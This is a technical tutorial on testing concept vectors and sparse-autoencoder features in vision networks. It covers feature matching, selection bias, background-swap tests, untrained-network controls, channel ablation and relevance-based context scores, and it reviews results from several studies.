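The feature's activation at each position is a weighted sum of the channels plus a constant, with negative results set to 0. The feature is therefore active at exactly the positions that a concept vector eᵢ with a suitable bias would mark. The map is as linear as one from a supervised vector, and the two vectors can be compared by cosine similarity. They differ only in training, since eᵢ is learned by reconstructing activations instead of matching a mask.

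Two variants are common. A *TopK* autoencoder keeps the k largest feature activations at each position and sets the rest to zero, so whether a feature is active also depends on the other features' activations there. A *Matryoshka* autoencoder is trained to reconstruct x from only the first m features, for several random values of m. This encourages the early features to represent general patterns and counteracts *feature splitting*, where one concept is spread over several narrow features.

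### Using a word as the concept vector

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Training moves the embedding of an image closer to the embedding of its caption and further from those of other captions. The embedding t of the word "horse" can then serve as a concept vector.

In the usual transformer version, a matrix P projects the class token into the space that images and text share, which gives the image embedding. To make a map, we apply the same projection to every patch token x and compare the result with the text embedding t. Because (Px)·t = x·(Pᵀt), Pᵀt is a concept vector for the normalised tokens just before the projection. In practice, we divide the dot product by the lengths of Px and t to get a cosine similarity.

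CLIP's training compares captions only with the embedding of the whole image, so the embeddings of single patches may not match the words that describe them. The last attention layer also mixes information from different patches. MaskCLIP skips this mixing so that each patch keeps more of its own information.

The cut-off also has to be chosen carefully. If a patch on a horse has a similarity of 0.26 to "horse" and a patch of meadow has 0.21, a cut-off at zero marks both. One can tune the cut-off on held-out masks, or label each patch with the most similar word from a list. Labelling from a list needs no masks, but it has the same weakness as model-made masks. If "grass" isn't on the list, the meadow may well be labelled "horse".

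Text-derived maps have names from the start, so they don't have to be matched to concepts. Researchers still have to choose the wording, such as "horse" or "a photo of a horse", and choosing it by trying many phrases on the test masks inflates the score.

A bad map can mean that the tokens don't encode the concept or that the word's embedding points in the wrong direction. Training a supervised vector on the same tokens helps to tell these apart. If that vector segments the concept well, the tokens encode it and the problem is the word's embedding. Word vectors also work only in the shared space or the layer just before it, so they can't be used to test early layers or a network without a text encoder.

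### Matching features to named concepts

Factorisation and autoencoders produce numbered directions, or features. Finding out whether feature 1,662 detects "wheel" requires annotated images and a rule for pairing features with concepts. The simplest rule is to score every feature on every concept and keep the highest-scoring feature for each concept.

Beattie and colleagues fit a classifier, σ(w·fᵢ + b), for each pair of a feature and a class, and keep the feature with the lowest cross-entropy. The classifier has only two parameters, so it can set a cut-off but can't combine features.

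One-to-one matching underestimates autoencoders that split a concept. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", where one feature might respond to stripes and another to bellies. Their method, *Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit*, builds a small group of features for each concept:

1. Pick the feature that best matches the concept's labels.
2. Remove the examples that this feature already covers.
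3. Pick the feature that best matches the remaining examples, and add it to the group. The group is active when any of its features is.
4. Stop when the F1 score no longer improves or the group reaches its maximum size, three by default.

Suppose a dog covers patches 1 to 6. Feature A is active on patches 1 to 4, B on 1 to 3, and C on 5 and 6. A and B have the best individual scores, but B covers no patch that A misses. The pursuit picks A and then C, which together cover the dog exactly.

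With groups of up to ten features from one 2,048-feature Matryoshka autoencoder, the pursuit reached an F1 of 0.40 on COCO labels, after subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder. Combining the ten best individual features gave 0.16. Klotz and colleagues recommend choosing each feature by F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because other features in the group can make up for one feature's low recall.

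#### Why the best of thousands looks good

Suppose 5 of 100 test images show a concept, and each feature is active in a random 5% of the images. These features are unrelated to the concept, and their average F1 is about 0.05. The table gives the typical F1 of the best feature when there are many to choose from.

| Features to choose from | 5 of 100 images show the concept | 100 of 2,000 images show it |
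|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 16,384 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

(The last two rows give the median of the best score, assuming independent features.)

The best of 16,384 features is typically active in three of the five images that show the concept and in only one of the others. This makes it look like a fairly good detector, but on new images it is again active in a random 5%, and its expected F1 drops back to 0.05. Features of a real autoencoder overlap, so the effective number of candidates is smaller, but the problem is the same. It is worst for rare concepts, where a few coincidences are enough to make a feature look good, and searching groups of features makes such coincidences even more likely.

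The usual remedy is to choose the feature or group of features for each concept, the autoencoder and the other settings on one set of annotated images, then score only the chosen features on a separate set.

Repeating the procedure with random directions or an untrained autoencoder shows how much the autoencoder's training adds. This is useful even with clean splits, because a random direction in a trained network's activations can truly match a concept. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison with ImageNet classes in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. For each feature, they found the smallest WordNet category, such as "whale", that included all the classes on which the feature was active, then calculated the share of that category's classes on which it was active.

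Across all layers of the transformer DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 autoencoder features had a share above 99%, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the 61,440 original channels, so chance explains very few of the 479. However, the 479 include features active on only one class, which automatically get 100%. These autoencoders, like those of Klotz and colleagues, used only the class token, so the results don't show whether the features can locate anything.

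### How well the features match object masks

Beattie and colleagues tested location directly. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on activations for 100 million ImageNet patches, taken from the final layer of DINOv3 ViT-L/16, a transformer trained without human labels. They then matched the features to the 151 classes of ADE20K, whose labels they had not used to train the autoencoders. Each image had 256 patches.

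The baselines were semi-NMF, k-means clustering with 16,384 clusters, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. The researchers chose the models using ADE20K's training images and reported scores on its validation images, so the selection should inflate the scores only slightly.

| Method | Active features per patch | Mean average precision | Purity | Classes found |
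|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 0.031 | 0.80 | 3% |
| PCA | 256 | 0.093 | 0.61 | 8% |
| Semi-NMF | 256 | 0.088 | 0.70 | 8% |
| ReLU autoencoder | 379 | 0.224 | 0.75 | 26% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 6.5 | 0.319 | 0.81 | 45% |
| Matryoshka with TopK | 64 | 0.389 | 0.79 | 58% |

(Purity is the share of a feature's 16 strongest patches that have the same label. A class counts as found if its best feature has an average precision of at least 0.3. The paper also gives 41% for the classes found by the plain Matryoshka version.)

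Average precision here scores a ranking of patches, so it can't be compared with an IoU and doesn't measure outlines finer than a patch. If every patch has one of 151 labels, a constant map gets a mean average precision of 1/151, or about 0.007. The best autoencoder scores far above that, but for more than 40% of the classes, no feature reaches 0.3.

The k-means row shows why purity is a poor measure of a map. With 16,384 clusters for 151 classes, there are over 100 clusters per class on average. A cluster that is almost entirely road has high purity, but it may cover so little of the road in the dataset that its recall is too low for a usable map.

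The comparison with PCA and semi-NMF is less clear because the reported versions of both use 256 components, so the autoencoder has many times as many features to choose from. Choosing features on one set of images and scoring them on another removes lucky matches, but a larger set can still have a real advantage because it can contain more specific features. The results show that these autoencoders make better maps than these baselines, but not that they would do so with the same number of directions.

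Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good maps either. The plain Matryoshka version had more than three times the reconstruction error of the ReLU autoencoder, but it matched the classes better. If a few masks are available, they are a better basis for choosing an autoencoder than reconstruction error.

With Matryoshka autoencoders, mean average precision rose from 0.076 in layer 14 to 0.319 in layer 24, the last layer. This fits the earlier finding that vectors shared by all images often do better in deeper layers. However, features from layer 22 did better than those from the last layer at telling apart butterfly subspecies that mimic each other.

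The researchers also tried Perception Encoder, an image-text model, with the best type of autoencoder. It reached only 0.110, compared with 0.389 for DINOv3. They suggest that training on images alone produces activations that are easier to split into sparse features. But Perception Encoder's paper is subtitled "The best visual embeddings are not at the output of the network", so using another layer might narrow the gap. The result concerns discovered features rather than word vectors, so it doesn't show that text-derived maps would be poor.

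For parts, Beattie and colleagues trained autoencoders on about 56,000 fish photographs and tested them on 4,600 others with masks for ten body parts. The autoencoders found seven of the ten parts, with a mean average precision of 0.543 across all ten. Parts that covered more patches had higher scores. They conclude that rare parts are harder to discover. This is plausible, but some of the trend would appear anyway, because even a useless feature gets a higher average precision on a large part such as "head" than on "eye".

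The study doesn't compare the features with a supervised vector trained on the same patches, so it is unclear how much of the layer's information the features recover. Klotz and colleagues made this comparison for class tokens, and every type of autoencoder scored well below the supervised classifiers. The matched features therefore lacked much of the information about the concepts that the embeddings contained.

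### When a separate segmenter draws the regions

Other methods cut up the image before using the network's activations. ACE, an early example, divides images of one class into regions of similar pixels. It enlarges each region to the size of a full image, fills the empty space with a uniform colour, and runs the result through the network. It then clusters the regions by their activations, and each cluster is a candidate concept. Grobrügge and colleagues point out that the filling and rescaling distort the activations.

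HU-MCD uses the segmentation model SAM to cut out image regions. It passes each region's mask through the network along with the image, so the later layers ignore everything outside the region. It then groups regions whose activations lie close to the same low-dimensional subspace, and assigns each region to the group that fits it best.

In one study, 41 participants saw a highlighted region and chose the matching concept from five groups of examples. They were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with MCD, which works on grid positions without a segmenter. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute MCD's blocky regions to its grid, and HU-MCD's clearer concepts to SAM's training on human annotations.

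For the same reason, these regions should not be used to judge the network's maps. Suppose SAM's outline of a car has an IoU of 0.95 with the ground truth. If the network's activations put that region in the "car" group, the predicted mask scores 0.95, even if the network's own map would cover only the bonnet. The activations determine which group a region belongs to but don't affect its border.

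The IoU of a segment-first method therefore depends on both SAM's accuracy and the network's. A more informative score is the share of regions assigned to the right concept, reported separately from the IoU of the regions. These methods are still a good way to show people which concepts a network distinguishes.

### Is the label missing, or is the feature poor?

A low score can mean that the feature is bad or that the annotations don't describe what it detects. The quickest way to check which is true is to look at the feature's strongest activations outside the ground-truth mask. Klotz and colleagues' examples, which use labels for whole images, show several causes.

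| Concept | What the strongest images showed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Striped breast | birds with striped breasts, one of them mislabelled | wrong or missing labels |
| Orange upperparts | orange birds, mostly with the orange on the underside | a broader feature than the label |
| Sports ball | tennis scenes, one without a visible ball | a feature for the context |
| Purple underparts | no purple birds | no matching feature, probably because the concept is rare |

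Only the first case is an annotation error. The orange feature may be good, but it needs the label "orange". The tennis feature is a poor detector of balls, although it might match "tennis" well if the dataset had that label.

Beattie and colleagues found similar cases among the butterflies. The image that most strongly activated one feature for one of the species showed a mislabelled butterfly of the other. Another feature picked out a white patch on the forewing that isn't well documented as a way to distinguish the two subspecies, so that feature could not have scored well against any existing label.

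If the images don't settle the question, a supervised vector trained on the same layer can help identify the problem. If the vector does well on held-out images while the best feature does badly, the labels are good enough and the layer contains the concept, so the problem is the feature. The autoencoder may have split the concept across several features, in which case combining them may recover it. If the supervised vector fails too, the cause could be the labels, the layer or the grid.

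Correcting the labels only where the feature was active would bias the score upwards, because it turns false alarms into hits but doesn't label the examples the feature missed. It is safer to re-annotate a random sample of images completely and rescore all the candidate features on it.

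## Testing what a good or bad score shows

A concept vector can get a high IoU without the network having learned the concept. It may detect the surroundings in which the concept usually appears, or rely on colours and edges that an untrained network would pass on too. And even if the layer does encode the concept, later layers may ignore it. Low scores are just as ambiguous. To tell these explanations apart, one can change the background, the weights, the activations or the masks and see what happens to the score or the output. (This is only worth doing for a score that beats an all-white mask and a central blob and, for a local vector, the moved-mask control.)

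### Changing the background

A vector trained on photographs of cows in meadows may use the grass to find the cows, and its map can look right as long as the grass is there. Schwalbe and colleagues tested for this by pasting objects onto new backgrounds and scoring the maps against the objects' original masks. They used 20 concepts from Pascal VOC and 50 from ImageNet-S50, a subset of ImageNet-S, with three kinds of background:

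- photographs from Places205, a collection of 205 kinds of scene
- Voronoi patchworks, in which eight random points divide the image into cells and each cell shows a piece of a Places photograph
- artificial scenes, such as jungles, deserts and abstract patterns, from the image generator Würstchen

To compare backgrounds, they sorted the Places photographs into ten groups, such as roads, fields and rooms with machinery. They trained the vectors on ordinary photographs and tested them in seven networks: VGG16, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT, SWIN, YOLOv5 and DETR. The table shows how much the IoU of some Net2Vec vectors differs from their IoU on arbitrary pasted backgrounds, averaged over a late layer of each network.

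| Concept | Roads | Machinery | Indoors | Fields | Original photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red fox | −0.9% | −15.4% | −10.0% | +3.5% | +8.1% |
| Wild boar | +0.7% | −12.3% | −6.9% | +6.1% | +10.9% |
| African elephant | −2.2% | −15.8% | −12.6% | +5.5% | +10.4% |
| Cow | +0.2% | −17.9% | −19.1% | +8.8% | +14.7% |
| Horse | −0.1% | −15.1% | −12.5% | +8.0% | +7.9% |
| Cat | +2.1% | −0.3% | +8.4% | −1.9% | +10.6% |
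| Car | −6.8% | −27.5% | −17.8% | +10.9% | −6.2% |
| Street sign | −9.7% | −19.7% | −12.9% | +9.5% | −6.1% |

These changes are relative, so if the cow vector had an IoU of 0.50 on arbitrary backgrounds, its IoU would be 0.41 on machinery and 0.50 on roads.

Schwalbe and colleagues call the weak performance on road scenes alarming, and their conclusion gives wild animals on roads as an example. Their tables support the general claim only weakly. Roads lower the Net2Vec score for 55 of the 70 concepts, but the average change is −2.6%, compared with about −16% for machinery. The tables don't support the example of wild animals, because scores for most of the larger animals fall less on roads than the average concept's score. The largest drops on roads include those for boats (−10.9%), street signs and boathouses.

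A change of 1% or 2% is also too small to interpret. The figures for the fox come from only ten original photographs. With averaged vectors instead of Net2Vec, the fox's change on roads went from −0.9% to −2.4%, and the chair's went from −6.6% to +6.7%. But an average over seven networks can hide one that does badly, so these results don't show that any particular network is fit for use in a car.

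### Clutter and missing labels

Machinery lowers the score of almost every concept, and fields raise the score of most. Texture seems a more likely cause than context, because a room full of pipes has many more places that might resemble the concept than a wheat field does. Schwalbe and colleagues mention rich texture as a possible reason for the poor results on machinery.

Subtracting a background's average effect is one way to separate texture from context. The fox's −15.4% on machinery is within a percentage point of that background's average, and its −0.9% on roads is slightly better than average. Neither result suggests that the fox vector depends on natural surroundings.

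The cat vector is more convincing evidence that context affects the score. It gains 8.4% indoors, where the cow vector loses 19.1%, and loses slightly on fields, where most concepts gain. The sofa and television monitor vectors also gain indoors. Clutter can't explain why these concepts do better indoors, where other concepts are harder to find.

Subtracting the average isn't always enough, because some concepts react strongly to every background. Boats gain 14.0% on water but 18.0% on fields, so the gain on water alone doesn't show an effect of context.

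Missing labels are another possible cause, for example if the pasted street contains a parked car. Schwalbe and colleagues removed backgrounds for which an ImageNet classifier had the concept among its top five guesses. They note that this filter makes mistakes and may change the mix of scenes, but found the same trends without it, with generally lower IoUs. The 16.5% loss for potted plants on botanical backgrounds is consistent with the scenes containing real plants. Unlabelled cars may also explain part of the loss for cars on roads, although the researchers argue that label noise can't fully account for the losses for street signs and streetcars.

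Precision and recall also help explain the score. Clutter and unlabelled objects mostly lower precision, while a vector that depends on the usual background should mostly lose recall. Running the vector on the new background before pasting anything onto it lets a person check whether the marked areas show the concept or only something that looks like it.

### Is the bias in the training images or the network?

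Suppose a cow vector has an IoU of 0.60 on fields and 0.45 on roads. We train a new vector on cows pasted onto many backgrounds. If it gets 0.59 on fields and 0.58 on roads, the layer already had the necessary information, and the gap came from the images used to train the first vector. If it gets 0.60 and 0.46, the more varied backgrounds didn't help, so the bias may be in the network itself. Clutter and missing labels in the road scenes would also leave a gap, so we need to check for those first.

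Schwalbe and colleagues trained new vectors with all three kinds of background. The new vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the original ones. They did better on changed backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original photographs, so the original training images had caused at least part of the bias. The correction needs few extra images, since one changed version of each image worked about as well as 32. The patchworks had no clear advantage over plain Places scenes.

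Cows were among the concepts that improved consistently, even though the original cow vector did no worse on roads than on arbitrary backgrounds. The vector may have done equally badly on most unfamiliar backgrounds, a problem that comparing new backgrounds with each other can't reveal. Such a problem would also explain why the vector scored 14.7% higher on the original photographs.

Pasting could also lower the score, because a cut-out cow has unnatural edges. A simple control is to paste the cow onto a different meadow. If the score falls there too, the edges are probably the cause, and a vector trained on pasted images may have improved partly because it was fitted to such edges.

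The study gives stronger evidence that the training images are biased than that the networks are. It reports which concepts improved after retraining, but not how much the gap between roads and other backgrounds shrank.

### Repeating the fit on an untrained network

An untrained network still passes on information about the image. Its random filters respond to colours and edges, and a weighted sum of several hundred of them may well be able to find sky or grass. A high IoU for "sky" is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about skies. The control is to repeat the fit without the training:

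1. Replace all the network's weights with random ones, drawn in the same way as at the start of training. If the network uses batch normalisation, recompute its stored averages by passing some images through it.
2. Fit a new concept vector at the same layer, with the same images, masks, loss and number of steps.
3. Tune the cut-off again and score the vector on the same test images.
4. Repeat this with about five sets of random weights.

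"Sky" might score 0.70 in the trained network and 0.62 in the untrained ones, while "car" scores 0.45 and 0.10. Training then added little for "sky" and a lot for "car", even though "car" has the lower score in the trained network. A vector fitted to the raw pixels is a useful second control, because many random layers in a row can scramble information that was easy to read in the image. A trained layer should beat both controls.

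The concept-vector studies described so far don't seem to include this control, so the published evidence is indirect. Zhou and colleagues ran Network Dissection on snapshots of an AlexNet during training. Channels that detect objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images (about 3% of the full training run). One channel detected snowy mountains at step 2,446, and two others detected roads before changing to cars and airplanes. This suggests that object detectors come from training, but a weighted sum of channels might detect objects earlier than any single channel does. Colours seem to need less training, since untrained networks produced colour formulas in the study of clustered compositional explanations.

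An early layer of a trained network is a weaker baseline than an untrained network, because it doesn't show how much of the later processing would have worked with random weights. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) tests a segmentation rule that starts from one patch of an object and marks connected patches with similar activations. On 547 images, the best IoU was 0.19 in the earliest layer and 0.39 in the middle layers. The loosest thresholds gave about 0.10, probably because nearly every patch was marked. The early layer therefore contained some useful information, but much of the score depended on later processing.

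### Removing channels

To test whether a network uses a concept, you have to change its activations and see how the output changes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), using a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They set channels in the last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could still tell one class from all the others. The table shows the results for "ski resort".

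| Channels removed, out of 512 | Accuracy for "ski resort" (guessing: 50%) | Accuracy over all classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important channels detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The other classes gave similar results. On average, removing a class's 20 most important channels reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. The researchers ranked the channels on training images and measured the effect on separate images, so luck in the ranking can't explain the result.

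However, they chose the channels by their effect on the class and only then checked which concepts the channels matched. This shows that some important channels detect sensible concepts, but not that a channel with a high IoU for "snow" is important. To test this, one would rank the channels by their IoU for "snow", remove the best ones, and compare the damage with that from removing equally active channels that don't match snow.

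In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues did choose channels by IoU, using a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 channels that best matched trees reduced tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed in place, and the network filled in the parts that trees had hidden. This is good evidence that the tree channels help draw trees. But a generator's channels produce the object instead of responding to it, so the result doesn't apply directly to classifiers.

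*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* argues that a part of a network represents a concept only if it both responds to the concept and, when removed, takes away the concept's role in the prediction. It finds the evidence for single channels unconvincing, because removing one channel lowers performance on a class by only about 8% on average, and by 50% in an extreme case. These figures come from *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), which found that removing one channel rarely changes overall accuracy much but causes significant losses for some classes.

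The VGG-16 results partly address this objection. If a class depends on about 20 channels, removing one should usually have a small effect. The objection still applies to the claim that a single channel represents a concept, but it is much weaker against a concept vector, which combines many channels.

A small effect can also be due to redundancy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes two units in a small digit classifier that both help recognise the digit six. Removing either one did little damage, but removing both made the network misclassify a large share of the sixes.

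Setting a channel to zero can also cause damage that has little to do with the concept. If the channel is almost never zero, this may happen because the later layers get an input unlike those they received in training. Replacing the channel with its average value is a useful second test.

### Removing a concept vector

One can also remove a whole concept vector w from every activation pixel a:

a′ = a − [(w · a) / (w · w)] w

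In the four-position example from the first section, the vector (1, −1) perfectly separated the concept from the background. Removing it has the following effect.

| Position | In the concept? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | yes | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Top right | yes | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Bottom left | no | (2, 3) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Bottom right | no | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The dot product with (1, −1) is now 0 everywhere. No other linear rule can separate the concept either, because the values inside it (2 and 1) lie between the values outside it (2.5 and 0).

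We then run the rest of the network on the changed activations. If its predictions get worse by more than they do when we remove random directions that change the activations by the same amount, the network was using something along w. If they don't, we should fit a new concept vector to the changed activations before concluding that the network ignores the concept. In a layer with hundreds of channels, another direction may still contain it.

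### Tracing a detection back to a concept

Removing a concept vector shows how much it matters overall. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a vector contributed to one particular detection by combining concept vectors with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a saliency method.

LRP starts from the score of a detection and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 8 and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, they receive 6 and 2. LRP repeats this layer by layer down to the image. *Global-to-local Concept Attribution* stops at the concept's layer, keeps only the relevance in the direction of the concept vector, and passes that part down to the pixels. The resulting map shows which pixels contributed to the detection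 through the concept's direction.

The tests used two object detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, and concepts such as "ear", "eye", "plant" and "wheel". Each map was scored by the share of its positive relevance that fell inside the concept's mask. Net2Vec vectors from their best layer usually scored highest, and layers where these vectors had a higher IoU also had a larger share of relevance inside the mask. For vectors trained to classify whole images, higher accuracy didn't correspond to a larger share, so their accuracy is a poor guide to whether a detection uses the concept itself.

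The examples in which the "wheel" vector contributed most tended to show wheels of similar size and orientation on similar types of vehicle. Net2Vec also favoured large examples of a concept. The researchers suspect that such vectors capture particular views of a wheel more than wheels in general.

Deleting pixels in order of relevance is a way to check whether the maps reflect how the detector works. The detection score fell faster than it did with random deletion. This test is fairly easy to pass, because almost any map that highlights the object should do better than random pixels. Comparing the concept vector with random vectors in the same layer would reveal more about the concept.

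They also looked at detections of people and found positive relevance on surfboards, skis and stop signs. The images show that context can contribute to a detection, but not how much.

### How much detectors depend on context

In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues measured the size of such effects in two segmentation models (UNet and DeepLabV3+) and two object detectors (YOLOv5 and YOLOv6). They treated each channel as a concept, used LRP to trace its relevance back to the image, and calculated a *context score*, the share of the channel's positive relevance that lies outside the object. A channel that detects waves might have a high context score for "boat" but a low one for "bird", if it responds to the wave-like texture of the bird's feathers.

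The context scores were tested by replacing the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and recording how much each channel's relevance changed. The correlation between the scores and these changes was 0.69, and the two typically differed by 0.16 to 0.20, depending on the model.

They also calculated the context score from the activation maps alone. The correlation was nearly as high, at 0.65, but the typical difference rose to between 0.36 and 0.48, because activation maps greatly overstated the use of context. A channel for spotted skin responds to every giraffe in the picture, even when the detection is of only one. Concept maps have the same limitation, so a map that marks a dog next to a frisbee doesn't show that the frisbee detection depends on the dog.

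Setting channels to zero confirmed that how strongly a channel activates isn't the same as how much the model uses it. In all four models, zeroing the most relevant channels first lowered the output more than zeroing the most active ones first.

Some detections depended on context. In one image, YOLOv6 no longer found a frisbee after the researchers edited out the dog. Setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in images with a dog and made no significant difference in images without one. The missed frisbee is therefore an extreme case, and editing the image may have changed more than the dog channels.

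Removing "person" channels affected surfboard detections more than removing "surfboard" channels affected person detections, and in some images removing "person" channels made the detector miss the surfboard. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. The relevance that Motzkus and colleagues found on surfboards may therefore be real but matter little for detecting people.

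### Why a score can be low

#### The labels

If many of the map's false positives do show the concept, the labels are wrong. Masks made by a model can be particularly poor. In 2020, Bau and colleagues scored channels against a segmentation model whose mean IoU was only 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts, so some of the channels' low scores must reflect errors in the masks. The IoU between two people's outlines of the same sample of images shows how high a score one can reasonably expect.

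#### The grid

If the score is close to the ceiling found by shrinking and re-enlarging the masks, the grid is too coarse, and the best thing to try is a layer with a finer grid.

#### A non-linear encoding

To test for a non-linear encoding, like the one for near and distant cars in the earlier example, one can train a small network with one hidden layer on the same activation pixels. This network may learn to recognise the concept by itself, so one should repeat the test on an untrained network's activations.

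| | Linear vector | Small non-linear network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Untrained network, case A | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Untrained network, case B | 0.08 | 0.45 |

The values are invented. In case A, the trained layer probably encodes the concept in a non-linear form. In case B, the small network gets almost the same score without any trained features, so most of the score comes from the small network itself.

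#### Only part of the object

A network may recognise dogs mainly by their heads. If heads make up 20% of the dogs' area, a map that marks exactly the heads has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.20 and an IoU of 0.20. Calculating recall separately for heads, legs and bodies would show that the map marks only heads, and so would scoring it against masks for "head". To test whether the network itself relies on the head, one can cover the head in one copy of an image and an equally large part of the body in another, then compare how much the "dog" output falls.

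A channel with a low IoU can still be good at detecting whether a concept is present. The VGG-16 channel that best matches airplanes has an IoU of 9.0%, but a simple threshold on its highest activation separates airplanes from other ImageNet objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Its outline could be poor because it responds to only part of the airplane, but the strict activation threshold and errors in the model-made masks also lower the IoU.

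### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Recall falls on unfamiliar backgrounds | The vector relies on the surroundings | Retrain it with pasted backgrounds and see whether the gap closes |
| Most concepts do badly on the same background | Clutter | Subtract the average loss and run the vector on the empty background |
| An untrained network scores almost as well | The concept is easy to read from colours or edges | Compare with a fit on the raw pixels |
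| Removing the concept vector doesn't change the output | The network ignores the concept or has another copy of it | Fit a new vector to the changed activations |
| A detection disappears along with a nearby object | The network relies on context | Set the nearby object's channels to zero, in images with and without it |
| The false alarms show the concept | Missing labels | Re-annotate a random sample |
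| The IoU is close to the ceiling | Coarse grid | Try a layer with a finer grid |
| A small non-linear network does much better | Non-linear encoding, or the small network does the work | Repeat both fits on an untrained network |
| Precision is high and recall is low | The map covers only part of the object | Calculate recall for each part |
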